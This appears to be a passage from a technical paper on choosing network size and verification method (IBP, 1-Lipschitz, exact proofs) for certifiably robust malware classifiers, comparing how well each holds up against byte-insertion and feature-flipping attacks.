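A small network is the best choice when the proof must be exact and verification time is limited, especially if the network has had only ordinary or adversarial training, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments on digits. It should still have hidden neurons unless a linear model has passed the same tests. On the BODMAS features, going from a linear model to four hidden neurons increased certified accuracy far more than going from four to sixteen.

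Extra width is easier to justify than extra layers, and it is worth trying when IBP-based training is an option and the guarantee covers an ℓ∞ ball or a separate range for each feature. Mao and colleagues' small digit classifiers are about the size of the MalBeWare networks, and they gained a lot from extra width. IBP can also certify new files quickly, so a wider network need not cause long delays.

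A large 1-Lipschitz network makes sense when every file needs a certificate within milliseconds, there is plenty of training data, and ℓ2 distance describes the attack well. The last condition is the hardest to meet for programs and documents, because an attacker who can insert a block of bytes or flip a binary feature may move the input much further than the certified radius. Against such attacks, a small model verified for a limited number of feature changes offers more protection than a billion-parameter network certified only within an ℓ2 radius.
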